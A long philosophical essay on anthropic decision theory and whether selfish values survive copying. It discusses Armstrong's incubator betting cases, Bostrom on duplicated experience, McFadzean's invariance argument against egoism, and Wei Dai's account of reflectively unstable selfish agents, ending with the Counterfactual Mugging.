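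The physically selfish Jack pays the same price as a copy-altruist who adds up the copies' gains, but his expected value is half of hers. This difference matters for people with mixed values. Someone who gives equal weight to psychological selfishness and to the total for all copies should pay up to 60p. If she combines psychological with physical selfishness instead, she should pay up to about 57p.

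Armstrong concluded that selfishness is underspecified. In ordinary life nobody has an exact copy who might have existed instead, so the two attitudes always lead to the same choices, and the usual meaning of "selfish" fits both. They lead to different choices when a man can travel by a machine that scans him, builds a copy elsewhere and destroys the original. A psychologically selfish man can use it without worrying, but a man who cares only about his particular body will refuse.

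One extension may still be better than the other. People who had seen only sparrows and crows might have disagreed about whether a penguin was a bird, but the question still had a good answer. We can compare the attitudes by asking what makes the first two rows different. If Jack and Roger would be exactly alike and the machine would put either one in the same room, the two heads worlds are qualitatively identical. An anti-haecceitist would say that there is only one such world. She could not then give each version a probability of 1/4, which physical selfishness requires.

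This problem disappears if the rooms differ and "Jack" means whoever is in room 1, because the heads worlds then differ in which room is occupied. But Beluga, playing devil's advocate against his own conclusion, asked why a selfish man should identify with whoever would have been in his room if the coin had landed the other way. He cares about his past and future selves because of how they are connected to him, but he has no such connection to that person, and being in the same room doesn't seem to provide one.

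lackofcheese replied that a selfish man still has to decide how much to care about each person he might actually be. If he knows that he is in room 1 but not how the coin landed, he could be the room's occupant after heads or its occupant after tails. He can't be anyone in the world where room 1 is empty, so he can ignore it. This is a good answer for a man who knows his room. It is less clear that someone who doesn't yet know it should reason in the same way.

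### Learning which copy one is

lackofcheese used this difference to criticise the lower price. Suppose a man values his own happiness, averaged over all the people he might be. Before he knows his name he will pay up to 50p for the coupon. Then he learns that he is Jack. He can now ignore the world that contains only Roger, which leaves a 1/4 chance of losing x and a 1/2 chance of gaining 1 − x, so he will pay up to £2/3. If he had learned that he was Roger, the same calculation would have given the same price.

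He therefore knows in advance that his price will rise whatever name he hears, even though his name has no effect on the payoffs. He can be exploited because he would sell a coupon for 55p before learning his name and buy it back for 65p afterwards, losing 10p for certain.

Armstrong answered that such a man combines two incompatible policies. He averages over the people he might be, as a halfer would, but drops the worlds where he doesn't exist, as a thirder would. The psychologically selfish Jack in the table avoids this. Even when he knows his name, he counts the loss that Roger would have suffered if Roger had been the only person, so his price stays at 50p.

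This makes him consistent, but it is an odd way to be selfish. Suppose he knows that he is Jack and someone offers him the coupon for 55p. The policy of buying is worth ½ × 45p − ¼ × 55p, or 8.75p, to Jack on average. He still refuses, because a man called Roger might have existed instead of him and lost the 55p. Jack now knows that he isn't Roger, even if Roger can be described as another version of him.

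The forum user Wei Dai raised a more general objection in the comments on Armstrong's 2011 post. Someone takes 100 people off the street and tosses a coin. She tells 99 of them how it landed and tells the other person the opposite. You hear "heads" and can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin landed heads. The obvious answer is that you should pay up to 99 cents. But if you average only over the people who heard "heads", a ticket bought for x dollars gains 1 − x in the heads world and loses x in the tails world, so you should pay no more than 50 cents. An agent who reasoned this way would learn from evidence only when it ruled out a world completely, so in a universe so large that everything happens somewhere, the agent would never learn anything.

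Armstrong replied that one should average over all 100 people, which does give 99 cents. Wei Dai answered that this doesn't match Armstrong's account of the incubator, where a selfish woman who learns that she is in room 1 is supposed to pay up to ½ for a ticket on heads. If she averaged over everyone in her world, she would pay up to 2/3. Armstrong replied that learning her room changes what a selfish woman wants as well as what she knows. Before she learns it, she values the tails world by averaging over two people, and afterwards its value to her depends on only one of them. He advised her to keep to the policy she would have chosen before learning her room, since otherwise someone could exploit her.

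Physical selfishness handles the case of the 100 people, but it brings back the problem of the presumptuous philosopher. In Armstrong's version, a small universe contains one such philosopher and a large one contains a trillion trillion identical philosophers. If he cares about their total winnings, he will bet on the large universe at odds of a trillion trillion to one. Armstrong thinks this is no longer paradoxical, because the large universe really would contain that many winners. He also says a selfish philosopher would bet at even odds, since he would collect only one prize.

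By Armstrong's own account, however, this is true only if the philosopher is psychologically selfish. Suppose any one of a trillion trillion possible philosophers could have been the small universe's only inhabitant. A physically selfish philosopher ignores that universe except in the unlikely case that *he* was its inhabitant, so he accepts the long odds. Beluga acknowledged that selfish agents who pay £2/3 face this objection, but didn't think it was strong. Anthropic decision theory therefore moves the choice between SSA and SIA into the agent's values, where the same difficulties reappear. Someone who is sure she is selfish still doesn't know how to bet if she has never considered worlds where a copy takes her place.

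### Whether a second copy adds anything

The copy-altruist who adds up her copies' welfare assumes that a pleasure enjoyed by two identical people is worth twice as much as one enjoyed by a single person. If the second copy adds nothing, the tails world is worth 1 − x instead of 2(1 − x), and the most she would pay falls to 50p. This differs from averaging because the presence of outsiders would raise an averager's price towards £2/3, while hers would stay at 50p however many there were.

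In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in exactly the same state. Duplication is the thesis that there are two, and Unification that there is only one, produced by both brains. This question is separate from personal identity, because one person might have two experiences at once and two people might literally share one.

Bostrom defends Duplication partly by considering pain. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would create no further pain, and torturing someone would do no harm if an exact copy of the resulting brain state already existed elsewhere. If the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere, so under Unification nobody could cause any pain or pleasure.

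Unification would also make it hard to learn from observation. If the cosmic background radiation has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin, many observers will measure 2.7 and a few will measure 3.1 by mistake. In an infinite universe, Unification would reduce each exact kind of experience to a single instance, so the mistaken readings would no longer be rare. Under Unification, your brain might also stop producing experience tonight merely because it had entered a sequence of states that some distant brain went through long ago.

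These are good reasons to think that what we feel and do matters even if we have distant copies, but weaker reasons to think that doubling the number of copies doubles the value. Someone could accept that two copies have two experiences and still deny that two identical pleasures are twice as good as one.

Wei Dai, in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, describes a case that supports this denial. You and everyone you know live in a simulation, and 100 identical copies of it run in perfect step on separate computers. The organisation that maintains them is running out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one for certain, or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one either way. Wei Dai would keep one copy for certain and expects most people to agree, because extra copies seem to add little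 as long as one survives.

People are cautious with money because the first hundred pounds is usually worth more to them than the last. Ordinary caution about risk would explain this preference only if the same were true of copies, which is the question at issue. Another commenter on the post tested the intuition by supposing that someone else was certain to keep 50 further copies running, which makes the gamble look much less frightening. So the preference may be mainly a fear of losing the whole world, in which case it is weak evidence about the value of the second copy or the hundredth.

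*Replication Ethics* (Kent 2017) considers a case without risk, in which we can run a conscious emulation of a woman called Alice on an isolated computer, with an environment rich enough to make her life worth living. We could run exactly the same life N times, either on many computers at once or repeatedly on one, or we could run N different people's lives. Copying Alice would probably be cheaper, since it requires only one brain scan, so anyone who valued the options equally would have a reason to fill the computers with Alice. On the view that Kent calls replication futility, once Alice's life has been lived, repeating it adds nothing of value to the universe.

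In the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *duplicating universe* (2015), a god watches the universe from beginning to end, decides that it was good on the whole, and plays it again. On what Schwitzgebel calls the summative view, this doubles the total goodness. He is torn between that view and three others. People may prefer different lives partly because they value variety, and someone can prefer N different people to N copies of Alice and still think that two Alices are better than one.

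The forum post *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* discusses the more radical position that the number of physical copies can't matter because it isn't well defined. A case from Bostrom shows both the appeal and the limits of this position. A computer made of copper wire runs a conscious program. Someone slides a thin insulating sheet along the middle of every wire and component, so that each half runs the program separately, and then moves the halves apart. Bostrom argues that one stream of experience becomes two when the insulation goes in, because the halves can respond differently to different inputs only once they are insulated.

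If the insulation leaks, there may be no whole number of experiences. Bostrom suggests that there could be 1.78, for example, all of which feel exactly like the original. A fractional number can still be meaningful. If the tails world contains q times as much experience as the heads world, a copy-altruist who adds should pay up to q/(1 + q) pounds for the coupon. This is 50p when q is 1, 64p when q is 1.78 and 67p when q is 2.

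Wei Dai asks whether a selfish hedonist should count his copies in the same way, so that doubling their number doubles his pleasure. He couldn't feel the doubling. But he couldn't feel it if the copies were in pain either, and on Bostrom's view there would then be twice as much pain.

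## Whether the swap argument refutes egoism

An egoist values her own good for its own sake, because it is hers. McFadzean argues that no coherent agent can keep this value once she recognises that she might have copies. He published the argument in December 2025, with ChatGPT 5.2 listed as co-author, as part of a project on designing artificial agents that can examine and revise themselves. *Axionic Papers* (2026), a reader's study notes on the project, summarises the definitions and the proof. Their author calls the notes interpretations and refers readers to the Axionic Agency Lab for the authoritative texts.

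### McFadzean's theorem

McFadzean's agent has a model of the world and a model of her own role in it. Suppose the world contains two instances of her, A₁ and A₂, and only A₁ survives. She values a history at 1 if "I" survive and at 0 otherwise, so this history is worth 1 if "I" stands for A₁ and 0 if it stands for A₂. McFadzean says that the two cases differ only in the representation, not in any physical fact. He concludes that "I" doesn't denote anything stable enough to value.

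The formal version uses three definitions:

- A model-preserving relabelling, π, reassigns the names of the entities in a model while leaving its structure and all its predictions about non-indexical observables the same.
- A valuation V is representation-invariant if V(h) = V(π·h) for every history h and every model-preserving relabelling π.
- A valuation is essentially indexical if V(h) ≠ V(π·h) for at least one such h and π.

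McFadzean also assumes that if a model-preserving relabelling turns one description of the world into another, and both make the same predictions, a coherent agent must not value them differently just because of the relabelling. He calls this the Semantic Coherence Postulate.

The theorem concerns a model in which no non-indexical predicate distinguishes a from b, and swapping them preserves the model. It states that if "me" stands for a, any valuation that favours whoever "me" stands for is essentially indexical. To prove this, McFadzean takes a history h in which a gets what the egoist wants for herself, such as survival, and b doesn't. The egoist values h highly. In π·h the names are swapped, so b survives and a doesn't. The egoist still favours a, so she values π·h less, although McFadzean holds that both histories correspond to the same physical world. By the postulate, she must give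 up her valuation.

An egoist might try to keep her self-interest by attaching "me" to one copy, but she would have no justification for choosing that copy. McFadzean says that choosing at random would make her no more coherent. He concludes that she should value only what stays the same under every relabelling. This doesn't require her to be kind. *From Parfit to Invariance*, a post introducing the argument, gives the example of an agent who cares only about paperclips. That agent can still protect herself, as long as she does so for their sake.

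McFadzean says that no rule of equal valuation follows from the theorem. For copies, however, something close to one does. Suppose an agent adds up the welfare of a and b with weights r_a and r_b. Swapping the copies changes her total from

r_a u_a + r_b u_b to r_a u_b + r_b u_a.

These are equal for all possible levels of welfare only if r_a = r_b. If she adds up welfare in this way and cares about either copy, she has to care equally about both. She could also care about neither, like the paperclip maker, or only about whichever copy is worse off. McFadzean's condition is therefore strong and needs a strong argument.

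### Moving the names but not "me"

The proof swaps a and b in the history but keeps "me" referring to a. If "me" switches to b as well, the egoist's valuation doesn't change. Her values, like those of the selfish twins on Castor and Pollux, are equivariant and fail only the stricter condition of invariance.

McFadzean compares "me" to the origin of a coordinate system. Physicists need some origin to describe where things are, but the laws of physics don't depend on which one they choose, and he thinks a coherent agent's values shouldn't depend on "me" either. The comparison works better for the egoist than he allows. Suppose a hiker at position x wants to be close to her tent at position y. If we move the origin, both positions change by the same amount s, and

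|(x + s) − (y + s)| = |x − y|,

so she is as far from the tent as before. If we add s only to the tent's position, the distance usually does change, but then we have moved the tent. The hiker's wish to be near it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of coordinates, even though it is a wish about where *she* is.

McFadzean could reply that "me" is not an item in the world, so there is nothing to move along with a and b. On this view, a description without indexicals leaves nothing out, and values should depend only on what such a description contains. His argument depends on this premise that values must range over uncentred worlds. The premise enters through his definition of a model-preserving relabelling, which has to preserve only predictions about *non-indexical* observables. The person who survives and the person who doesn't can agree on all of these predictions and still expect different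 things to happen to them. If "I will survive" counted as a prediction, the two descriptions would make different predictions, and the postulate wouldn't apply. An egoist can therefore accept the postulate and reject only the restriction to non-indexical predictions, because it leaves out the one thing she cares about, which is what happens to her.

The project's own assumptions make the restriction harder to defend. In *The Axionic Commitments* (2025), McFadzean adopts the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics and treats credence as an agent's uncertainty about which branch it occupies. His agents therefore have beliefs about centred worlds. He could reply that these beliefs are only tools, since even a paperclip maker needs to know which arm it controls, but their usefulness as tools doesn't show that there is anything wrong with having desires about centred worlds too.

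The same document describes value as "agent-relative", by which McFadzean seems to mean that values belong to agents and are not objective moral facts. The paperclip maker's values are its own in this sense even though they aren't about the paperclip maker itself, so there may be no contradiction.

*I.6 — Kernel Formal Properties*, another document in the project, lists tests that an agent's design has to pass. In one, the tester relabels everything while preserving its structure, and the agent must rank its actions as before. A selfish agent can pass this test if the relabelling includes "me". It fails a second test, in which the tester duplicates the agent and swaps "me" and "other", and the agent's valuation must stay the same, because it prefers being the copy that does well. McFadzean attributes this failure to reliance on labels, but an agent can ignore labels completely and still care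 which position it is in.

### A history with one survivor

Another problem with the proof is that no single history h can both satisfy the theorem's assumptions and provide the unequal outcome that the proof needs. If a survives in h and b doesn't, then "survives" is a non-indexical predicate that is true of only one of them. If the model covers the whole of h, a and b are therefore distinguishable, and swapping them is not a symmetry. If h is fully symmetric, then π·h = h, so V(h) = V(π·h) for any valuation V, however selfish.

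On a more charitable reading, the model may cover only the laws of nature and the situation at noon, when a and b are exactly alike. One of them dies at one o'clock. The assumptions can then be true at noon, but h and π·h describe two ways the afternoon could go, with a surviving in one and b in the other. A haecceitist would let an agent value these differently.

Anti-haecceitism suits McFadzean better, because it gives him a single world to value. But as with Adams's two globes, that world contains two predicaments, and each copy can hope to be the one who lives. Similarly, the laws of physics apply equally to every field, but a farmer can still hope that lightning strikes a field she isn't standing in.

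### Two nationalists with one motto

In his 2017 paper on anthropic decisions, Armstrong asks whether identical agents must have identical preferences. He imagines two nationalists who both believe "my country right or wrong" but live in different countries. They share a motto, but they may want opposite outcomes if their countries go to war. If we replaced "my country" with "France" for one and "Spain" for the other, their beliefs would differ. Selfish copies likewise all think "everything to me!", but they disagree about which outcome is better because each wants the gain for herself.

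The nationalists do not contradict themselves, and neither do the copies. Their motto corresponds to a single function, V(h, x), whose result depends on x. McFadzean asks for a function of h alone. The egoist could provide one by replacing "me" with "a", but this would no longer be egoism, because a copy who turned out to be b would value a's life and not her own. McFadzean is right that choosing a in this way would be arbitrary.

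The philosopher Thomas Nagel worked out the distinction between these two kinds of value in 1970, before he had copies in mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains, his general form for a reason was a predicate R such that, for every person p and event A,

if R is true of A, then p has a reason to promote A.

If R is "reduces the amount of misery", it doesn't mention p, and everyone has a reason to promote the same events. Philosophers now call such reasons agent-neutral. They call reasons agent-relative when R mentions p, as in "is in p's interest". In his 1979 lectures *The Limits of Objectivity*, Nagel gives the example of something that would benefit Jones and harm Smith. If everyone has a reason to promote his own interest, Jones has a reason to want it to happen, and Smith has "the same reason" to want it not to happen. Nagel considers agent-relative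 reasons objective too, because other people can understand them without sharing them.

Egoism can therefore be a fully general principle, but Philip Pettit argues in *Non-Consequentialism and Universalizability* (2000) that anyone who generalises reasons like "this would benefit my children" must also become a relativist about conclusions. If each copy says "it is right that I get the medicine", both statements can be true only if "right" means right relative to the speaker. This is awkward for someone who thinks egoism is the true morality, but not for someone who just wants the medicine.

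Pettit's examples also show how much McFadzean's argument would rule out. A parent's concern for her own child and a person's concern to keep her own promises depend on "my" as much as selfishness does. Suppose each copy has a daughter, and the daughters are copies of each other too. A symmetry would swap the mothers and the daughters together. By McFadzean's condition, neither mother could place more final value on her own daughter's life than on the other girl's. Few people would think that a mother who valued her own daughter's life more was making a semantic mistake.

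### Selfish choices made in ignorance

Symmetry still has an effect on the egoist when she doesn't know which copy she is. Suppose that there are exactly two copies, and that a choice gives them welfare u_a and u_b. If she has credence ½ in being each copy, the expected value of the choice for her is

½u_a + ½u_b = (u_a + u_b)/2.

Swapping the copies only changes the order of the two terms. She therefore meets McFadzean's condition in every choice she makes in this state of ignorance, even though she cares only about herself.

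For example, suppose she can choose between giving 10 units of welfare to a and nothing to b, or giving 4 units to each.

| What she knows | 10 to a, 0 to b | 4 to each | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with credence ½ in each | 5 | 4 | 10 to a |
| She is a | 10 | 4 | 10 to a |
| She is b | 0 | 4 | 4 to each |

A copy-altruist who adds up the copies' welfare would compare totals of 10 and 8 and choose the first option in every row. Until the egoist learns which copy she is, she ranks all options just as the copy-altruist does, because her expected welfare is half the total. If she learns that she is b, she no longer ranks them the same way.

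The resemblance also depends on her having equal credence in being a and being b. If her credence in being a is 0.3, giving 10 units to a is worth only 3 to her, while giving 10 units to b is worth 7. Her choices then change under the swap even though she doesn't know who she is. Anyone who, like Adlam, allows any division of credence between copies has to accept that a selfish copy may favour one over the other. Even on Elga's view, the egoist chooses impartially because of her ignorance, not her values, so she would stop doing so if she learned the number on her door.

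### What might single out one copy

An egoist may still want to base her concern on something more solid than the word "I". In *Against the Recovery of Egoism* (2025), McFadzean rejects several candidate features, all for much the same reasons. If both copies have the feature, she needs "me" again to choose between them. If only one has it, her values are "brittle", because she may discover another copy that has it. And if she divides her concern among the copies, McFadzean says she has already given up egoism.

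Continuity is the most popular candidate. We usually care about our own future partly because our later selves will have our memories and character and will have come from us in the normal way. Derek Parfit showed how one person could have this relation to two later people. In his best-known case, surgeons transplant each half of a man's brain into a different body. The two people who wake both seem to remember his life and have his character. He can't be identical to both, because they are two people, and there is no reason to say that he is one rather than the other. But if only one transplant had succeeded, we would say that he had survived. It is hard to believe that the success of the other amounts to his death.

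David Lewis tried to reconcile this with the ordinary view that identity is what matters, with a model in which two people overlap before the operation. Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, replied that continuity, unlike identity, can hold between one person and two and can come in degrees. He concluded that we really care about psychological continuity and connectedness, and that identity matters only derivatively. Moore and Gottlieb, in *Never forget where you came from*, summarise a related case, the Branch Line, in which a machine makes a replica of someone without destroying the original. The replica is not the original, yet on Parfit's view the original has as much reason for special concern about the replica's future as about his own.

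*From Parfit to Invariance* praises this work but says that Parfit left room for a special concern for oneself that doesn't require strict identity. McFadzean's theorem is supposed to remove it. He points out that if A divides into B and C, continuity gives A no reason to favour B. This is true of A before the division. Afterwards, B's experiences tomorrow will continue B's experiences today much more directly than C's will. Let r(x, y) measure how strongly x's present is connected to y's future, and suppose that everyone values

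V(h, x) = Σ r(x, y) u_y(h),

where the sum covers every future person y. Before the operation, the man's connections to the two patients are equally strong, so he cares equally about both. A few hours after they wake, each patient has a stronger connection to his own future and cares more about himself. Neither of them has changed his values or needs a special label. The man's concern before the operation wasn't impartial either, since it extended to his two successors and not to the stranger in the next ward.

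In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick offered a way to keep identity itself. On his theory, a later person is you if he continues you closely enough and nobody else continues you as closely. If two people tie, neither is you. Nozick illustrated this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Suppose a few members keep meeting in Istanbul, believing the rest are dead, and then learn that a larger group has been meeting in America. The Istanbul group would have been the Vienna Circle if its members had been the only ones left.

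Nozick's theory can single out one copy as the original person only when the copies differ. In Al's experiment, the two men who wake are equally close to Al in their memories, but only one has his body, so the theory can identify that man as Al. When Parfit's patient divides into two equal halves, his successors are equally close to him, so the theory can't identify either one as the patient. The theory also makes a patient's survival depend on what happens in another operating theatre, which is a strange thing for his self-interest to depend on.

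Being the original works differently. McFadzean says that histories with the same predictions may differ on which instance came first, depending on how finely one describes them. That could happen with a program that people repeatedly stop and restart, but researchers assembled Al's duplicate overnight, and no change of description would make him the man who went to bed. Someone could coherently value the original's welfare for its own sake. This value would even be representation-invariant, because the history of going to bed moves with the names, but it wouldn't be selfish. A duplicate with this value would give up his own life for Al's, and would care less about being tortured once he learned he was the duplicate.

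The same is largely true of location and substrate, the physical material an agent runs on. A copy who valued the welfare of whoever is in room 1, or of whoever has a brain made of neurons, would stop caring about herself if she learned she was in room 2 or inside a computer. McFadzean objects that the laws of physics are the same everywhere, so favouring one place means basing one's values on an arbitrary origin. But most people who care more about what happens nearby mean near *them*, and like the hiker, they don't need an origin.

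A person can also coherently rely on a feature that someone else might turn out to share. For example, a woman who leaves her house to "my only grandchild" may later learn that she has another. She will then have to decide what she wants, but nothing was wrong with her earlier wish.

McFadzean also considers an agent who gives more weight to copies that run for longer or on more hardware. He says this is a way of distributing concern, not a defence of egoism, which seems right. Last, he considers an egoist who dismisses copies as too unlikely to matter, and objects that her values should be able to handle any symmetry with a non-zero probability. Her values can do this. Suppose she is 99% sure nobody copied her last night, and thinks that if somebody did, she is equally likely to be the original or the copy. Her credence in being the copy is then 0.5%, and she gives the copy's good that much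 weight in her selfish choices.

None of these features gives the egoist what she wants, since any copy who lacked the feature would have to stop being selfish. But she doesn't need one, because the duplicate who is about to suffer has the same kind of interest in avoiding it as Al would, even though he isn't the original and nobody wants to say he is special. If egoism is a mistake, the mistake must be caring about someone in a special way merely because she is oneself.

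### Whether "because it is mine" is a reason

Nagel thinks that complete indifference to other people's pain is a mistake, though not a contradiction. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, he imagines a severely burned man in hospital who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks why his neighbour's pain should give him any reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel calls the question crazy and answers that "pain is awful", and that the neighbour's is just as awful as the man's own.

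Nagel argues that pain is simply bad, not just bad for the person who has it. If it were bad only for that person, then looking at my headache from outside, I would have to conclude that I have a reason to take aspirin, but that there is no reason for me to *have* an aspirin. Everyone who tried to avoid pain would be pursuing something with no impersonal value. Nagel thinks the burden of proof is on those who deny that pain is simply bad. A person in pain wants it to stop because it is bad, and he finds it bad without first adopting the aim of avoiding it. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel adds that the idea of oneself plays no part in the basic perception that pain is bad. The natural judgement is that the experience should stop, "whoever is having it".

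In *Pain and the quantum leap to agent-neutral value* (1990), George Carlson objects that my neighbour's pain may be as awful as mine without giving me a reason to want it to stop, unless the awfulness is itself agent-neutral. Carlson argues that Nagel never shows this. If two copies, a and b, have the same burns, the pain is exactly as bad for b as it is for a. An egoist can agree, since her motto already treats them alike in this respect, but she denies that what is bad for b is therefore bad from a's point of view.

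This is a fair objection to treating Nagel's argument as a proof, but he admits it isn't one. He thinks it is self-evident that pain is bad, and compares denying this to Hume's example of a man who would rather see the whole world destroyed than scratch his finger. Such a person need not contradict himself or expect anything false, but Nagel still thinks he is unreasonable. I have a reason to take the aspirin because of what the headache is like, and it seems odd for that to be a reason only for me. Nagel's argument also works for any two patients. Making them copies removes any doubt that their pains feel the same, but the egoist never claimed that her own pain felt worse.

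However, he concludes only that pain is agent-neutrally bad "at least in part". Other people's pain therefore gives us reasons, but our own may still give us extra ones. He also warns against assuming that all reasons must be agent-neutral, which he compares to assuming that all of reality must be physical. He recognises reasons that come from people's own projects, commitments and personal ties, and leaves open how far each person may give priority to her own interests. McFadzean's theorem, by contrast, would rule out any such priority as a final value.

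Guillot and O'Brien (2022) defend a special concern for oneself in *Self Matters*. They imagine a trial in which one of ten participants has taken a new diabetes drug and the other nine have taken placebos. The researchers then discover that the drug will very probably paralyse whoever took it. If you are a participant, you will feel sorry for that person. If you learn that you are that person, you will react differently, and Guillot and O'Brien argue that you have reason to. Now suppose the ten participants are copies who already know everything about the trial except which participant they are. A copy who learns that she took the drug learns only who she is, so McFadzean's ideal agent would not consider the outcome any worse after hearing the news.

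Kieran Setiya denies that there is any such reason. In *Selfish Reasons* (2015), he argues that to think of someone as "me" is to think of the person one knows immediately, without inference or testimony. He then asks why knowing a person in this way should make anyone care so much about her. He allows that people may love themselves, as they may love anyone, because of the humanity they all share. Guillot and O'Brien reply that this makes self-concern optional. On his view, a person who hated herself would have no special reaction to learning that she had taken the drug, but they think it would still matter to her.

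Guillot and O'Brien's own explanation starts from agency. When you act, the person you change directly is yourself. Setiya grants this but says that it makes you valuable to yourself only as a means to your ends. Guillot and O'Brien answer that people don't normally use themselves as tools. A woman with a paralysed hand might use it as a tool, pushing it around with her other hand in order to type, but she doesn't use her good hand in this way. When she acts, she sets the ends and chooses the means. Guillot and O'Brien argue that in valuing anything, she must also value herself as the valuer, much as it would be absurd for an Olympic champion to treasure her medal but have no faith in the judges.

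This analogy supports less than Guillot and O'Brien need. The champion has to trust the judges' verdict, but she doesn't have to care about their welfare. A woman could likewise trust her own judgement about what matters and conclude that her own fate matters no more than anyone else's. One could also object that being a source of value is a reason to care about everyone who is one. Guillot and O'Brien anticipate this objection and agree that each of us should recognise the same standing in others. But they say that a person already presupposes her own role when she decides what to do, whereas she can always question what other people have decided.

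They also describe the self as the *site* of action. You can act directly only as yourself, in the present and in the actual world, and they think this is why a meeting now matters differently from one next week. This idea is promising for copies because it gives each a way to pick herself out without any distinguishing feature. If a copy raises her arm, she moves only one of the two arms, even if she can't say whether it belongs to a or b.

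Perfect copies raise a difficulty for the idea. When one woman decides to raise her arm, the other makes the same decision for the same reasons, and on Armstrong's theory each should choose as if she were choosing for both. If we count the shared decision as the source of the action, that source is in both women, and it is less clear why either should have a special concern for only one of them. If we count each woman's own movement as the source, she keeps her special concern, and this seems closer to what Guillot and O'Brien mean by changing something directly.

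Even if they are right, their conclusion is not egoism. Following the philosopher Richard Wollheim, they say that my future matters to me in a way that yours doesn't, but not that it matters *more*. Wollheim pointed out that insuring my own house against fire and not yours doesn't mean I would rather yours burned down. Concern for oneself also doesn't have to be concern for one's own welfare. A resistance fighter may care deeply about what becomes of her because she wants to act rightly, and may give up her life for that reason.

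Suppose that the two burned copies know which beds they are in, and that there is only one dose of painkiller. Nagel's argument gives each a reason to want the other's pain to stop, but it doesn't establish how strong that reason is compared with her reason to want the dose herself. Guillot and O'Brien's argument gives each copy's own pain a special significance for her, but it doesn't rank the two pains. A copy who didn't care at all about the woman in the next bed would be unreasonable by Nagel's standard, but these arguments don't show that she would be mistaken if she cared and still wanted the dose for herself.

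## What happens to selfish values when an agent is copied

If a woman is copied and then keeps the only painkiller for her own burns, she may not be making a mistake. But before the copying, she might have wanted the painkiller to go to the copy, especially if it would help the copy more. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) and the discussion below it, Wei Dai argues that the usual kinds of selfishness have this problem. An egoist who expects to be copied therefore has a selfish reason to stop being an egoist.

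Values are reflectively stable if an agent who has them would not choose to replace them, even if she could. Dai claims that indexical values are unstable in this sense, which is different from McFadzean's claim that they are incoherent. Dai's egoist can be coherent at every moment. Her difficulty is that she knows her successors will want something different from what she wants now.

### One unit for me or two for her

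Suppose that a machine is about to copy a woman. Afterwards, one of the two resulting women will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for herself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist regards both of them as her future. If she gives weight p to the life of the woman who will choose and 1 − p to the other life, the two options are worth

p and 2(1 − p).

She prefers the second option whenever p is below 2/3. If she weights the two lives equally, the options are worth 0.5 and 1, so she hopes the chooser will be generous. Then the machine copies her, and one of the women learns that the choice is hers. If she cares only about what she will feel, the options are now worth 1 and 0 to her, so she takes the 1 unit.

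Before being copied, the egoist would give up as much as half a unit of expected pleasure for a pill that made both successors care about each other equally. Her reason would be entirely selfish, since the pill improves the future she expects to have.

Linking the copies' decisions doesn't remove the conflict. If both women faced this choice at once, each would get 1 unit if both were selfish and 2 if both were generous. On Armstrong's theory, two selfish copies would be generous, because they would know they were going to choose alike. In Dai's example, only one of them has a choice, so she gets nothing in return for being generous.

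The conflict also depends on whom the egoist counts as herself. Suppose she cares only about the body she has now. If the original woman will make the choice, she wants to take the 1 unit, both before and after the copying. If the new woman will make the choice, the egoist wants her to give 2 units to the old body. But the new woman wakes up caring only about her own body, so she takes the 1 unit.

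### Three designs for a selfish agent

To find out where selfish values come from, Dai asks how one could build an agent that has them, and describes three designs:

- In the perception design, the agent's values depend only on what she perceives. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed, works like this. It predicts its future inputs by Solomonoff induction and acts to get as much reward from them as it can.
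- In the description design, the agent's values concern the whole world, but they include a detailed description of one individual, which her designer put there when creating her. She cares about whoever fits it, and this never changes.
- In the narrowing design, the agent starts by caring about everyone. Each time she observes something, she stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. She soon cares only about herself, because nobody else shares her whole history.

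A narrowing agent behaves like the woman in the copying example. Before the copying, both successors share all her observations, so she cares about both. When one successor learns that she has been chosen to decide, she has made an observation that the other hasn't, so she stops caring about the other.

An agent who cares about whoever fits a fixed description avoids the conflict, because the woman before the copying and the two women after it all want the same thing. If both copies fit the description equally well, each cares about both, and the chooser gives away the 2 units. If only the original fits, both women care about the original, and the duplicate will sacrifice her own pleasure for her.

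### The Counterfactual Mugging

Dai's original argument against the perception and narrowing designs uses a problem without copies, which Vladimir Nesov introduced in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what people will do, tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

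Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After the coin has landed tails, paying simply costs you $100. If you had known about the deal in advance, you could have signed a contract that made you forfeit $1,000 for refusing. Nesov rules this out by supposing that you first hear of the deal after the toss.

As one of Dai's commenters pointed out, AIXI can't model a world that contains itself, because it considers only worlds that a computer could run, and no computer could run AIXI. This makes AIXI hard to apply to this example, so another comment describes a simpler agent that considers only two environments, one for heads and one for tails, and gives each a probability of ½. When this agent learns that the coin landed tails, it gives the tails environment a probability of 1. Paying can then only reduce its reward,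 so it refuses to pay.

A narrowing agent also refuses, but for a different reason. In Dai's version, she keeps the heads world in her calculations but no longer cares about the money of the person there, because that person saw heads. Paying is therefore worth ½ × (−$100) + ½ × 0 = −$50 to her. Before the toss, both agents would have rewritten themselves into agents that pay, if they could have.

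Some of Nesov's commenters discussed a rival called No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who *wouldn't* have paid Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability q and Omega with probability 1 − q, paying is worth $4,950(1 − q) and refusing is worth $10,000q. Paying is the better policy only when q is below about 33%, so an agent who expected a higher q would have no reason to turn herself into a payer. This shows that no policy is best against every predictor, but paying is still the better policy for an agent who expects only Omega.

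Dai doesn't apply the description design to humans because we aren't born with detailed descriptions of ourselves in our brains. Nesov replies that we don't need such descriptions, because a person's goals can point to whoever has those goals. He compares this to a number in a computer's memory that gives the position of some data in a file. The number still leads to the same data if we move the whole computer, but it leads to something else if we copy it to a computer with different files.

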